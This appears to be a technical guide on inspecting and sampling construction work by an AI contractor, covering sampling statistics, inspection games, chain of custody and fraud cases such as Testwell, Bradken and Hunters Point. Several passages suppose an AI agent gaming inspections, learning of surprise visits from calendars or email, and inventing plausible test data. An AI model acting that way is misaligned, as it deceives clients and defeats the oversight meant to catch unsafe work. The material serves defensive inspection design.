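The steel can change between the inspection and the pour if a machine knocks a bar loose or the agent makes a last adjustment. The inspector should stay until the first truck starts to discharge, or inspect again if the code expires. The block should apply only to the first truck, because stopping halfway through a pour can leave a weak joint in the slab. The client's release system should never release a pour automatically. If it breaks down, a named person should be able to issue a code by phone.

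### The cost of keeping machines waiting

An operator will object that waiting wastes the main advantage of its machines. If each of the 30 pours waits six hours, the job loses 180 hours, or seven and a half days of round-the-clock work. The client may have to pay for some of that time, because Masterspec warns that a late response at a hold point may entitle the contractor to an extension. The objection is serious, and similar pressure weakened the procedure at Hung Hom. Hartmann and Hansford accepted that the forms there were cumbersome, but did not accept that staff had been too busy to complete them.

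Much of the waiting need not add to the project's cost, because machines can fix steel for pour 13 while pour 12 waits. An AI contractor should be good at this sort of scheduling, and the fortnightly list of hold points lets the client book inspectors to match. Some work can't be rearranged this way, since a column can't be built until the slab beneath it is in place. Working on more fronts also means more inspections at once, so the client may need a second inspector on busy nights.

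Remote attendance saves travelling time. The inspector could watch live video while the client's assistant on site puts a wrench on whichever couplers the inspector names. That seems reasonable for the tenth pour of a familiar type and risky for the first. (A later section deals with what images can and cannot show.)

The client can also inspect less often once the contractor has shown consistent results. The South Australian rules let such a contractor propose cutting the specified checks by up to half. The proposal is itself a hold point, and a single nonconformance in that type of work brings back the full rate of checks. A change of model by an AI contractor should also bring back the full rate.

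In the data hall, every pour would still need a release code. The client might inspect all of the first six pours and then 12 of the other 24, announcing each choice only after the contractor had given notice that the steel for that pour was ready. The other 12 would get their codes within minutes. This would cut the waiting from 180 hours to about 108, and the agent couldn't predict which pours the client would skip. A fault in one of the 12 uninspected pours would go under concrete unseen, so the client would lose some protection. How much depends on how many pours the client inspects and how it picks them.

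## Deciding how many items to inspect, and which

Detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds at least one defect when a given number exist. Under the plan for the data hall's concrete, the client inspects 12 of the last 24 pours. If the client picks them at random and one of the 24 has a serious fault, the detection probability is 50%. With two faulty pours it is 76%, and with four it is 95%. But an inspection that finds one of four faulty pours may miss the other three, so a high detection probability means only that the client will probably learn that there is a problem.

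### How many couplers to test

Suppose a batch of N couplers contains d bad ones, and an inspector tests n of them at random, never the same one twice. (In the previous section, d stood for the chance that an inspector finds a defect. Here it is the number of defects.) The first bad coupler escapes if it is among the N − n that the inspector leaves out, which has a chance of (N − n)/N. If it does escape, N − 1 other couplers remain and N − n − 1 of them go untested, so the second bad coupler escapes with a chance of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these chances for all the bad couplers gives

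chance of missing all d = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1).

The detection probability P is 1 minus this product. Each factor has the form 1 − n/(N − i), where i runs from 0 to d − 1. The factors are usually close to each other, so the middle one can stand in for all of them:

1 − P ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d.

Solving for n gives the usual formula for the size of the sample:

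n ≈ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2).

The table applies it to the data hall's 2,000 couplers, for a detection probability of 95%. The times assume one minute per coupler.

| Bad couplers among the 2,000 | Couplers to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 58 | 1 hour |
| 40 (2%) | 143 | 2.4 hours |
| 10 (0.5%) | 517 | 8.6 hours |
| 1 (0.05%) | 1,900 | 32 hours |

If an inspector tests 58 couplers and finds nothing wrong, it means that had 100 couplers been bad, the inspector would probably have found at least one. It doesn't mean the steel is 95% likely to be sound, though people often read it that way. If 40 were bad, as in the earlier examples, a sample of 58 would miss all of them about 30% of the time.

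The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad coupler in the sample. If 5% of couplers are bad, an inspector who misses 20% of the bad ones tested has only about a 91% chance of finding at least one in 58 tests, and needs about 73 tests to get back to 95%.

For a given share of bad items, the number to inspect hardly depends on the size of the batch. If 5% of couplers are bad, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one bad coupler needs to check 57 out of 1,000, 58 out of 2,000 or 59 out of 20,000. Inspecting a fixed percentage of every batch therefore gives very uneven protection. If 10% of the data hall's couplers and 10% of its 40 piles are bad, a 10% sample of each is practically certain to include a bad coupler but has only a 36% chance of including a bad pile, because it covers just four piles. The client would have to test 21 piles to raise that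 chance to 95%.

### Where to inspect everything

Reliably catching a single bad coupler takes nearly as much work as testing them all. The client should therefore inspect every item where one defect could injure somebody or shut down the data hall. That means checking the steel cage and soundness of each of the 40 piles, and the couplers at the foot of each main column. Full inspection also makes sense where there are few items or the test takes seconds.

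Some tests damage what they measure, so the client can't use them on every item. The client can ask the designer for a structure that tolerates a few failures. If any section of the slab can lose two couplers and still carry its load, a sample only has to rule out more than two defective couplers in a section.

The inspector must also decide whether the sample should be large enough to catch bad work in each pour or only across all the pours together. Suppose each of the 30 pours covers 60 couplers, three of them bad, and the inspector tests five per pour, as in the acceptance criteria set out earlier. The inspector will almost certainly find a bad coupler somewhere in the 30 pours. But the chance of finding one at any given pour is only 23%, so on average concrete will set around bad couplers in about three pours before the inspector finds the first one. To have a 95% chance at a single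 pour, the inspector would have to test 38 of its 60 couplers. The first few pours are the best ones for testing that many, because they already justify the longest stops.

Measuring a defect rate takes a bigger sample than discovering that some items are defective. This matters when an AI inspector checks every coupler and a person samples the ones it has passed. If the person tests 300 and finds none bad, the defect rate among the passed couplers is probably below 1% (a common shortcut for this upper limit is to divide 3 by the size of the clean sample). But if the true rate is 2% and the client wants to know it to within one percentage point, the person has to test about 550.

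### When the builder knows what the inspector will pick

All these figures depend on every coupler having the same chance of selection. If the contractor knows which 517 couplers the inspector will test, it can install those properly and put the ten bad ones elsewhere. The detection probability is then zero, and a larger sample helps only if it includes some of the bad couplers.

Even partial knowledge of which items will be inspected makes an inspection less reliable. An inspector who tests only couplers within arm's reach of the slab's edge will learn nothing about the middle. This is a problem even if the contractor doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a machine is most likely to make mistakes in the middle of a dense mat of steel.

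### Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, a fire spread through seven of the eight towers at Wang Fuk Court, a housing complex in Hong Kong's Tai Po district, and killed 168 people. The contractor Prestige was repairing the towers, which were covered in bamboo scaffolding and green plastic netting. Hong Kong requires such netting to be fire-retardant.

On 29 October 2026, the government released an independent committee's final report on the fire. According to Sing Tao Headline (2026), the committee found that a carelessly discarded cigarette end started the fire, and it condemned both Prestige and Will Power, the consultant that was supposed to monitor the repairs. It also found serious failures at the Buildings Department and at the Independent Checking Unit, the government office responsible for checking work at the complex. The Irish Times' *Hong Kong leader apologises for deadly Tai Po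 fire* (2026) adds that the committee held four government departments partly responsible.

The flames reached the netting at about 2.58 p.m. and the roof less than a minute later (Apps, 2026, *It could send several hundred people to their deaths in a sea*). The committee's lead lawyer, Victor Dawes, said the non-retardant netting was very likely a key reason the fire spread so quickly (Leung, 2026, *Substandard work and evasion of oversight helped fuel deadly Hong Kong fire*).

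Criminal cases are still pending. ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, lists manslaughter charges against three people and both companies. According to the Hong Kong government's news site, officials blacked out passages of the report that might affect the trials. Much of the detail below therefore comes from evidence from investigators and the committee's hearings, and no criminal court has yet tested that evidence.

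Typhoons had damaged the original netting earlier in 2025. The anti-corruption commissioner said the suspects then bought 2,300 rolls of substandard netting at HK$54 each, enough to cover all eight towers, and later 115 compliant rolls at HK$100 each, according to The Standard's *Netting samples at Wang Fuk Court fail fire retardant tests*. Buying the 2,300 rolls at the lower price saved about HK$106,000. The owners were paying HK$330 million for the repairs, according to 吴 (2026), in *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告*, so the saving was about 0.03% of the price. The scaffolding subcontractor's manager recalled that Prestige's manager had insisted on netting that was not fire-retardant and refused to pay for any other.

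Accounts differ on why anyone then bought the compliant rolls. The commissioner said that a netting fire in the Central district in late October had made the suspects worry about spot checks. Dawes blamed advance notice of an inspection. The Standard reported from the first hearing that a surveyor from the checking unit messaged Will Power the morning before a planned visit. 吴 describes another message, on 27 October, in which a Will Power employee warned a Prestige employee that the unit would probably burn some netting the next day and told him to check which netting was fine. Prestige then had the subcontractor buy 115 retardant pieces. The Central fire may well have made people nervous, but the 27 October message and the order that followed it make Dawes's explanation stronger.

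The inspection itself was poor. China Daily (2026) describes the checking unit's own video from 28 October, in which an inspector held a lighter to the netting. It caught fire after about 15 seconds and burned for roughly 10 more until somebody blew it out. The inspectors still passed the sample, apparently believing it was retardant. 吴 dates this test a year earlier, to October 2024. Other videos of the test came from the contractor and the owners' corporation, and China Daily's report of 20 March 2026 says the committee suspected somebody had edited out the burning.

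The two kinds of netting were different shades of green. Will Power's staff attended the inspection in October 2025, and the committee's lawyers think they must have noticed the difference. The staff raised no objection, and in November the company told a meeting that the netting had passed.

Checking the paperwork gave no better protection. When the Labour Department asked for documents on the replacement netting, Prestige sent certificates from January 2024, which belonged to the old netting. RTHK (2026) reported that officers did not compare the two sets of documents. According to China Daily (2026), they had looked at the test results on the certificate but not at its date, and they lacked the expertise to tell whether it was authentic.

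*Inspection unit relied on complaints and self regulation before Tai Po fire* (The Standard) reports the checking unit's former head admitting that its system depended mainly on complaints from the public and on contractors policing themselves. The committee's lawyer said in his closing speech that such a system fails as soon as it meets a bad actor, but that nothing showed officials had arranged visits in advance for improper benefit (Sing Tao Headline reported both remarks). An official who arranges a visit in advance only to be considerate can still ruin the inspection.

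The first samples of netting that officials tested after the fire met the standard, but later samples from hard-to-reach places failed. Officials suspected that somebody had mixed netting that met the standard with netting that didn't, to escape detection.

Random selection would have made this kind of mixing almost useless. Only 115 of the 2,415 replacement rolls, or one in 21, were compliant. An inspector who picked one roll at random and had it properly tested would have had a 95% chance of finding it substandard. Testing two rolls would have raised the chance of finding at least one substandard roll to 99.8%. These figures assume that all the rolls were on the scaffold and that no older netting remained. If sound older netting had still covered half the scaffold, testing five random pieces would have given a 96% chance of finding the problem.

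Hong Kong now requires samples of scaffold nets. The Buildings Department (2025) announced audit checks on the fire resistance of nets, screens and tarpaulins. On 11 December 2025, the government announced a new system for sampling and testing scaffold nets. The department issued instructions to contractors eight days later, covering repairs and new buildings (Ashraf, *Independent committee starts work as HK moves to liquefy owners' group*, 2025). By April 2026, collecting samples had become mandatory, a senior official told the committee (RTHK, *'Specific oversight not the purview of Buildings Dept'*, 2026).

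Testing samples in a laboratory is a clear improvement on accepting certificates. It would still have failed at Wang Fuk Court if the contractor had been able to choose the samples, because the contractor could have cut them all from its 115 good rolls.

### Choosing between two places

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem, called an inspection game, since the 1960s, originally for arms-control treaties. The inspector and the inspected party each choose what to do while trying to anticipate the other.

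Suppose a slab in the data hall has two areas, the edge and the middle, and the inspector has time to check only one before the pour. A contractor who wants to save time will skimp on the couplers in one area. If nobody notices, the bad couplers will cost the client $30,000 at the edge or $90,000 in the middle, where the loads are higher. An inspector who checks the area with the bad couplers will find them, and the client will lose nothing.

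| Client's loss | Contractor skimps at the edge | Contractor skimps in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits the edge | $0 | $90,000 |
| Inspector visits the middle | $30,000 | $0 |

An inspector who always visits the middle protects the more valuable area, but the contractor will soon skimp at the edge and cost the client $30,000 every time. Choosing by coin toss is worse, because the contractor would skimp in the middle, escape detection half the time and cost the client an average of $45,000.

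The best choice lies between these two. If the inspector visits the edge with probability q, skimping at the edge costs the client (1 − q) × $30,000 on average, and skimping in the middle costs q × $90,000. Both come to $22,500 when q is 1/4. At any other q, one of the two would cost the client more than that, and the contractor could choose to skimp there. The inspector should therefore visit the edge a quarter of the time and the middle three quarters of the time, choosing at random each time. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

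The contractor has a mixed strategy too. If it skimps at the edge with probability r, the client's average loss is (1 − r) × $90,000 when the inspector is at the edge and r × $30,000 when the inspector is in the middle. These are equal when r is 3/4. A calculating contractor will therefore skimp mostly at the edge, where it gains less, because the inspector spends more time in the middle. A client who saw these results might decide that inspecting the middle was a waste and move the inspector to the edge, which would let the contractor skimp in the middle, where it gains more.

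The example assumes a contractor worse than most, one that always cheats somewhere and gains whatever the client loses. A real operator cares about its own costs, and penalties (discussed in a later section) can make honest work the better choice. The lesson about predictability doesn't depend on these assumptions.

If an AI contractor has the results of past inspections and its operator rewards it for passing, it may gradually put more care into the places where inspectors have looked before, even without any plan to deceive. It could also notice patterns that a human foreman would miss, such as an inspector always starting at the north-east corner.

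Honest mistakes, on the other hand, are not placed to avoid inspection, so it is more efficient to look for them where they are most likely or would do the most harm. This is why ARTC recommends setting the frequency of inspections by risk. The client doesn't know in advance which kind of fault it has, so it should use both methods. An inspector checking 60 couplers might draw 40 at random from the whole job and choose the other 20 on suspicion. Only the 40 random ones should go into the formula for detection probability.

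### Drawing the sample

For one of the data hall's pours, a sound procedure could look like this:

1. The client numbers every coupler from its own copy of the approved drawings.
2. The contractor declares the steel finished and files its own result for each coupler. Its machines then leave the area and stay out until the client releases the pour.
3. The client draws the numbers from a source that nobody on the project can predict or influence. Dice are good enough. So is a lottery result published after the contractor has filed its claims, with a written rule for turning it into coupler numbers.
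4. The inspector goes to every coupler on the list. One that the inspector can't reach counts as a failure until the contractor provides access.
5. The contractor learns which couplers are on the list only when the inspector is standing beside them.

The lottery method also lets the operator repeat the draw afterwards and confirm that the client did not single out particular couplers. The client should fix the rule before the draw. Otherwise the client, or an inspector who wanted to avoid a long climb, could redraw until they got a list they liked.

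People and language models should not make up the random numbers themselves. People avoid repeats and round numbers, and language models produce some numbers more often than others. If the AI inspector and the AI contractor use the same model, the contractor might guess much of the inspector's list by generating its own.

The fourth rule takes the most work to follow. Reaching a coupler in the middle of a mat may mean lifting out bars that a machine has just tied, and reaching netting on the thirtieth floor means climbing the scaffold. An inspector under time pressure will be tempted to check the next coupler along instead. Such substitutions turn a random sample back into a sample of convenient places, so the log should record each one and the reason for it.

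It is harder to surprise the contractor at a hold point, because the contractor tells the client when the work is ready. The contractor can know the time of the inspection, as long as it doesn't learn which items will be inspected until it is too late to correct them. At Wang Fuk Court, a day's notice was enough to buy and deliver 115 rolls. A machine might retighten 58 couplers in an hour, so even emailing the list on the morning of the inspection would be too early.

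The client should also make unannounced visits between hold points. At Wang Fuk Court, the warning passed from the checking unit to the consultant and then to the contractor, so as few people as possible should know about a visit. An AI contractor has more ways of finding out. If the agent can read the site's shared calendar, the gate bookings or the client's project email, it can learn of a visit from an inspector's parking reservation. The client should keep its inspection schedule on a system that the agent cannot read, and give its inspectors a standing pass to the site.

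### When the same fault repeats

The formula for detection probability assumes a random sample from the whole job, but inspectors often test a cluster of couplers in one place because moving around takes time. This is a poor way to save time if couplers in the same cluster tend to be good or bad together. With an AI contractor they often will be, because one machine running one copy of the software installed them all.

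Statisticians measure this tendency with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one coupler's condition tells the inspector nothing about its neighbours, and 1 if all the couplers in a cluster share the same condition. Suppose the inspector tests m couplers from one cluster and counts the bad ones. If each result has variance v (a measure of how much it varies by chance), the variance of the count is

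m × v + m × (m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first term is the variance that unrelated couplers would give. The second comes from the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of couplers that vary together. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so a sample of n couplers estimates the defect rate only as precisely as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated couplers would. This smaller number is the effective sample size. The table assumes 60 couplers and a ρ of 0.5. The value of ρ is a guess, which the client would replace with an estimate from its first results.

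| Clusters visited | Couplers tested in each (m) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 17 |
| 20 | 3 | 30 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 |

The inspector does 60 tests in every row, but testing 30 couplers from each of two clusters gives about as much information as testing four unrelated couplers.

Clustering affects the search for a bad batch even more. Suppose the 2,000 couplers fall into 20 groups of 100, each from one machine running one version of the model under one set of instructions, and every coupler in one group is bad. An inspector who tests 30 couplers in each of two randomly chosen groups has only a 10% chance of finding the bad group. Testing one coupler in each of the 20 groups is certain to find it and takes 20 tests instead of 60.

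Spreading the sample evenly across the groups is also more likely to catch a fault than drawing it at random from the whole job. If only half the couplers in the bad group are faulty, a random draw of 60 from the whole job has a 79% chance of including at least one faulty coupler. Drawing three at random from each group raises the chance to 88%.

The groups should be based on the likely causes of a shared fault. A worn wrench affects only the machine that uses it, whatever software that machine runs. A misread drawing can affect every machine that received the same instructions, and a fault in the model can affect every machine running that version. With four machines, two versions and three sets of instructions, there are up to 24 combinations, so testing three couplers from each would take up to 72 tests. A client who sampled all four machines on a single night might see only one version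 of the model and miss a fault in the other.

To form the groups, the client needs to know which machine, version and instructions produced each coupler. The operator supplies this information, and it could be wrong. The client can at least compare it with the times and places shown in its own camera footage. If the operator's records are doubtful, the client can instead group the couplers by night and by area of the slab.

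Every software update starts a new lot, which is a batch that the client accepts or rejects as a whole based on a sample. If the operator updates the model halfway through, the client has two lots of 1,000 couplers. To have a 95% chance of catching a 5% defect rate in each, the inspector must test 57 couplers per lot, or 114 in all, compared with 58 for a single lot of 2,000. If the operator updated the model every night for 20 nights, there would be 20 lots of 100 couplers. The inspector would then have to test 45 per lot, or 900 in all, which would take 15 hours instead of one. If the contract makes the operator pay for the extra hours, the operator will have a good reason to avoid updating the software until the couplers are finished.

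## Testing materials and hidden structure independently

An inspector can pick a delivery of concrete at random and still get a false strength result. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength 28 days after the pour, and several people or machines handle the sample during those four weeks. Any of them could spoil the sample, swap it or misreport the result.

### From the truck to the number

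To measure the strength of pour 12 in the data hall, someone takes wet concrete from a truck and fills a cylindrical mould. The cylinder hardens in damp conditions at a steady temperature, then a laboratory technician crushes it in a press. Its strength is the load at which it breaks divided by its cross-sectional area. A cylinder 100 mm across has an area of 7,854 square millimetres, so if it breaks at 330,000 newtons, its strength is 42.0 MPa.

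| Step | How the result can become false | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the delivery | The contractor offers its best truck, or adds water after the sampling | Draw the truck by lot once it has arrived, and sample where the concrete enters the formwork |
| Filling the mould | Someone uses a stronger mix, or leaves air pockets that make good concrete look weak | Have the inspector fill it and bury a numbered radio tag in the wet concrete |
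| Storing the cylinder | Frost or heat changes its strength, or someone swaps it | Use a locked box with a temperature logger, and keep the key |
| Carrying it | Someone swaps or cracks it on the way | Send the client's own courier, who checks the tag |
| Crushing it | The press reads too high, or nobody does the test | Check the press's calibration and send disguised samples of known strength |
| Recording the result | Someone changes a low number | Get the breaking load and the time directly from the laboratory |

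The chain of custody is the record of who held a sample from collection until the laboratory tested it. At each handover, both people sign, write down the time and check the tag. If nobody can say where pour 12's cylinder was one night, the client should not rely on its test result. Even a perfect record can't show that the concrete came from the right truck or that the laboratory crushed the cylinder.

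An AI contractor could corrupt most of these steps without touching a cylinder. If its agent prints the labels, books the courier and receives the results, one database error can attach a result to the wrong pour. The client should issue its own codes for the cylinders and keep the list that links them to pours. The laboratory then doesn't know which pour it is testing, and the agent can't redirect a result.

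Three American frauds each compromised a different stage of the testing process. Laboratory staff in New York invented results, a manager near Seattle altered results, and field workers in San Francisco swapped the samples.

### Testwell Laboratories

Testwell tested concrete for major New York projects, including Yankee Stadium and the Freedom Tower. Before a job begins, a laboratory can make trial batches of the proposed mix and crush samples to measure its strength. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *People v Kancharla* (2014), Testwell used a formula instead and certified that the results came from real tests. It also had a program that generated strength figures from the desired final result.

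Testwell also altered results from building-site cylinders. Its computer system flagged strengths that were too low, and supervisors then had the numbers changed. Investigators counted several thousand alterations on more than 100 projects, but the system did not show who had made them.

Several signs showed that the mix reports were false. Testwell charged $300 or $500 for them, although a report with real laboratory work normally cost about $4,000. Reports written months apart had improbably similar results, and some appeared within days even though the building code required longer intervals between tests. Investigators also found scores of blank reports that the company's owner, V. Reddy Kancharla, had already signed and stamped.

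Kancharla and his laboratory director briefly discussed the reports in 2004, and a grand jury indicted the company in October 2008, so the fraud probably lasted at least four years. A jury convicted Kancharla and a vice-president, Vincent Barone, in 2010. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Statement on the Sentencing of Testwell and Its Former Owner* (2010) reports a sentence of seven to 21 years for Kancharla and restitution of more than $1.7 million from the company. In January 2015, the New York Appellate Division cut both men's prison terms to between 16 months and four years in *People v. Barone*.

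In *People v Barone* (2012), the New York Appellate Division estimated that even on the prosecution's account, the fraud had brought in no more than $100,000 in 2008, out of revenue of about $20 million. A higher court later overturned the ruling's main conclusion but agreed that the illegal gains were a small part of the business. A client therefore can't assume that a busy, respected laboratory won't cheat because it has too much to lose.

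By February 2010, nobody had found structural problems with the concrete in the affected buildings, according to The Architect's Newspaper (2010). But owners had paid to find out whether their concrete was strong enough and still didn't know. The city responded by setting up a concrete unit that makes surprise site visits, runs its own laboratory and audits private laboratories' results. Testwell may not have been the only offender. In 2011, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced the indictment of a second New York laboratory over thousands of allegedly false concrete tests.

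Accreditation gives only partial protection against this kind of fraud. An accreditation body sends assessors to check a laboratory's staff, methods and equipment, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. This shows that the laboratory can do a test properly, but not that it did so on a particular job. Accredited laboratories also test proficiency samples, which are identical pieces of material that an organiser sends to several laboratories to compare their results. A laboratory that knows it is handling a proficiency sample can take special care.

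A blind reference sample avoids that problem because it looks like ordinary work. The data hall's client could have ten cylinders made from a weak mix, have another laboratory crush matching cylinders to find the mix's strength, and submit the ten under normal job codes. An honest laboratory would report about 25 MPa, while one that made up its answers would probably report a strength in the forties. If the laboratory invented one result in five, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of the ten results was invented.

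### The Bradken foundry

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings for the hulls of US Navy submarines, and the Navy set minimum values for the steel's strength and toughness. The foundry's laboratory did carry out the tests, but when castings failed, the director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed the results.

A foundry's lab director falsified steel test results for 32 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 productions of steel, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines. The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards.

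Court filings contained no evidence that Bradken's management had known before then. But after telling the Navy about the discrepancies, the company made misleading statements suggesting that they weren't the result of fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Bradken paid $10.9 million and agreed to install a laboratory information system with controls against fraud. Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. By her sentencing, the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines.

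Testing by a second laboratory would probably have exposed the fraud decades earlier. About half the castings were affected, so a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of including at least one with a false result. Retesting that casting would have revealed the false result if the steel was clearly below the limit, though steel just below it might have passed.

Reinforcing bars and couplers also come with certificates from their manufacturers. The data hall's client should cut pieces from bars already on site, take couplers from opened boxes, and have an independent laboratory pull them apart in a testing machine. The client's right to original readings should cover that machine too. Any correction should appear beside the original value, with the reason and the name of whoever made it.

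### Hunters Point

At the former Hunters Point naval shipyard in San Francisco, the false evidence was soil samples. The Navy had hired Tetra Tech EC to remove radioactive soil and prove that the remaining soil was clean enough. Workers were supposed to take soil from marked places, bag it, label it and send it to a laboratory. If a sample failed, the company had to clean that area again.

Two supervisors, Justin Hubbard and Stephen Rolfe, admitted replacing such samples with clean soil from elsewhere on the base. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced For Falsifying Former Hunter’s Point Naval Shipyard* (2018), Hubbard drove outside the marked area in 2012, filled a bucket with clean soil, and labeled the bags with barcode stickers that gave false locations. Rolfe estimated that he had told his team to fetch clean soil about 20 times.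 Each man received eight months in prison.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Office of Investigations Report No. 1-2014-018* (2016) describes how workers took soil from places they expected to be cleaner, then entered the required locations on the chain-of-custody forms. The forms were supposed to protect the samples, but they made the fraud more convincing, and everyone who later signed for a bag could have done so honestly.

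The U.S. Navy noticed suspicious samples in 2012. According to its cleanup website, it then reviewed more than 900,000 results and concluded that the contractor's data was unreliable. An outside review found more extensive problems than the Navy's draft assessment had. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) and two California agencies judged the soil data suspect in 90% of the survey units in one part of the shipyard and 97% in another. These figures include poor-quality data as well as possible fraud.

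The Navy had suggested reanalysing stored samples. EPA rejected this as proof that the soil was clean because workers had mostly not recorded GPS positions when taking the samples, some custody forms were missing or false, and former workers said that samples had spilled in the storage building.

In August 2026, a federal judge approved a $57 million settlement with Tetra Tech EC, nearly 13 years after the first lawsuit (Daily Journal, *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement*, 2026). Mission Local (2026) reported that nearly $12 million goes to seven former workers who brought the complaints, and that the cleanup may take another decade. The company had separately agreed to pay $40 million towards cleanup claims. It blamed rogue employees and said the settlement was not an admission of liability, according to Global Construction Review.

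In the data hall, the equivalent would be a machine that fills 30 cylinders from one strong batch and labels them as samples from 30 different pours. The client's inspector therefore has to watch the concrete leave the truck, then take the cylinder away. The Navy now pays contractors to monitor the sampling and sends new samples to approved off-site laboratories.

### When the contractor's own tests may count

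A contractor usually tests far more often than its client, so ignoring its results wastes information. The US federal rule for major highways mentioned earlier, 23 CFR 637, lets a state use these results under certain conditions. According to the eCFR text, qualified people and laboratories must have produced them, and the state's own tests, on samples taken independently of the contractor's, must have confirmed the quality of the material. A separate programme checks the testers and their equipment, and the state must have a procedure for resolving disagreements.

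All samples must be random. An outside laboratory may do only one kind of testing on a project, so the contractor's laboratory can't also verify its own results or settle a dispute about them.

An independent sample is taken at a different time or place, while a split sample is a single sample divided between two laboratories. The Federal Highway Administration's *Use of Contractor Test Results in the Acceptance Decision* (2004) explains why split samples can't validate a contractor's data. Both halves have the same origin, so comparing them can expose a faulty press or a careless technician but not a sample taken from an unrepresentative truckload. If a contractor swapped the concrete before dividing it, both laboratories would test the wrong concrete and get matching results.

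The contractor's workers may occasionally help collect an independent sample, for instance where the site is dangerous. The state must then choose the place or time at random, reveal it only just before sampling, direct the work and take the sample away immediately. It is not enough for the state to watch the contractor run the test.

Suppose the contractor tests six deliveries from each of the data hall's first two pours. The client tests three other deliveries from each, as the acceptance criteria require.

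| Who tested | Strengths in MPa | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 43.1, 44.6, 43.8, 44.2, 45.0, 43.5, 44.4, 43.9, 44.8, 43.3, 44.1, 43.3 | 44.0 | 0.391 |
| Client | 38.9, 45.2, 41.0, 46.6, 40.3, 43.0 | 42.5 | 8.88 |

To get the variance, the client subtracts the average from each result, squares the differences, adds them up and divides by one less than the number of results. The F-test then divides the larger variance by the smaller:

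F = 8.88 ÷ 0.391 = 22.7.

If both sets came from honest tests of the same concrete, the ratio would rarely be this high. For sets of these sizes, the limit is 4.04 at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The contractor's results vary far too little to match the client's.

The t-test compares the averages. It divides the gap between them by the amount of chance variation in that gap. When the variances differ, the formula is

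t = (44.0 − 42.5) ÷ √(0.391/12 + 8.88/6) = 1.5 ÷ 1.23 = 1.22.

The limit here is about 2.5, so the averages could easily differ this much by chance. A client who ran only the t-test would accept the contractor's data. The Federal Highway Administration warns that agencies have made this mistake, and says that a failed F-test means the data is not validated, even if the averages agree.

A failed test is a reason to find the cause, but it doesn't prove fraud. The contractor may have taken all 12 samples from a few trucks, or recorded averages as single results. While the client looks for the cause, it can accept the concrete without counting the contractor's 12 results, because its own six meet the acceptance criteria for both pours.

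Passing both tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the contractor's results had a realistic variance of 8.0, the averages would have to differ by about 3.0 MPa before the t-test flagged a difference. With 60 contractor results and 30 client results from ten pours, a difference of about 1.3 MPa would be enough. The client should keep running the comparison as results accumulate, but restart it when the concrete mix or the contractor's AI model changes.

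### Signs of invented data

A person who invents measurements tends to make them too regular. In one part of Hunters Point, EPA examined 43 trench areas that the Navy had not already marked for resampling. The plan required workers to take radiation readings in different places, but in a third of these areas the readings fell within such a narrow range that the workers had apparently not done so. Some samples supposedly from the most radioactive spots had lower readings than samples from random spots.

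Overused final digits are another warning sign. If a laboratory reports strengths to the nearest 0.1 MPa, each final digit should appear about 18 times in 180 results. Sixty results ending in 5 would need an explanation, although a technician's rounding habit could be an innocent cause.

Checking a test result against other records can show that it was invented. A lab can't have measured a 28-day strength 12 days after the pour, or crushed 40 cylinders on one press in ten minutes. At Hunters Point, the on-site and off-site laboratories recorded significantly different weights for some samples. Testwell assigned two steel inspectors to more projects than they could have covered full time.

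An AI agent can avoid all these mistakes. With a few lines of code, it can generate strengths with the right average and spread, random final digits, believable weights, and test times within the laboratory's opening hours. No statistical test of the file alone can reliably distinguish such numbers from real ones.

The agent still doesn't know how strong the concrete in a particular truck is unless somebody tests it. Split samples are therefore useful for catching invented results, though they can't expose a swapped sample. Suppose honest results from two halves of a sample differ by more than 3 MPa only about 5% of the time, and real strengths vary between trucks with a standard deviation of 3 MPa. If the contractor invents its result for each pair by drawing from the right overall distribution, about 48% of the pairs will differ by more than 3 MPa. Among six pairs, the chance that at least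 two differ by that much is about 3% with honest testing and 87% with invented results.

The contractor has to submit its test results before seeing the client's. The US highway guidance *Quality Assurance* tells states to get the contractor's data within 24 hours of the end of sampling and to withhold their own results until it arrives. For a 28-day strength test, the data hall's contract should count the deadline from when the specimen is crushed.

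The contractor will know which samples it shared, so it could test those honestly and invent results for the rest. Independent samples remain the main protection because the contractor can't influence them. If pour 7 is weak, tests on the client's own cylinders will show it, whatever the contractor reports.

### What a client can learn after the concrete has set

Sometimes the client has no trustworthy sample, or a result makes it doubt work already hidden by concrete. In either case, it can use nondestructive testing, which measures hidden properties without damaging the work, for instance with sound or radio waves. Drilling out a core does some damage but provides more direct evidence. The accuracies below are rough guides for skilled operators and vary with the equipment and the structure.

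| Method | What it measures | Typical accuracy | Main blind spots | Use on the data hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Strength of a cylinder drilled from the structure | About 10% for the average of three | Everywhere except the drilled spots | Settle a dispute about a pour |
| Ultrasound | Speed or echo of a sound pulse | Thickness within a few percent; strength within about 20% after calibration against cores | Anything behind a large void | Look for voids at the feet of columns |
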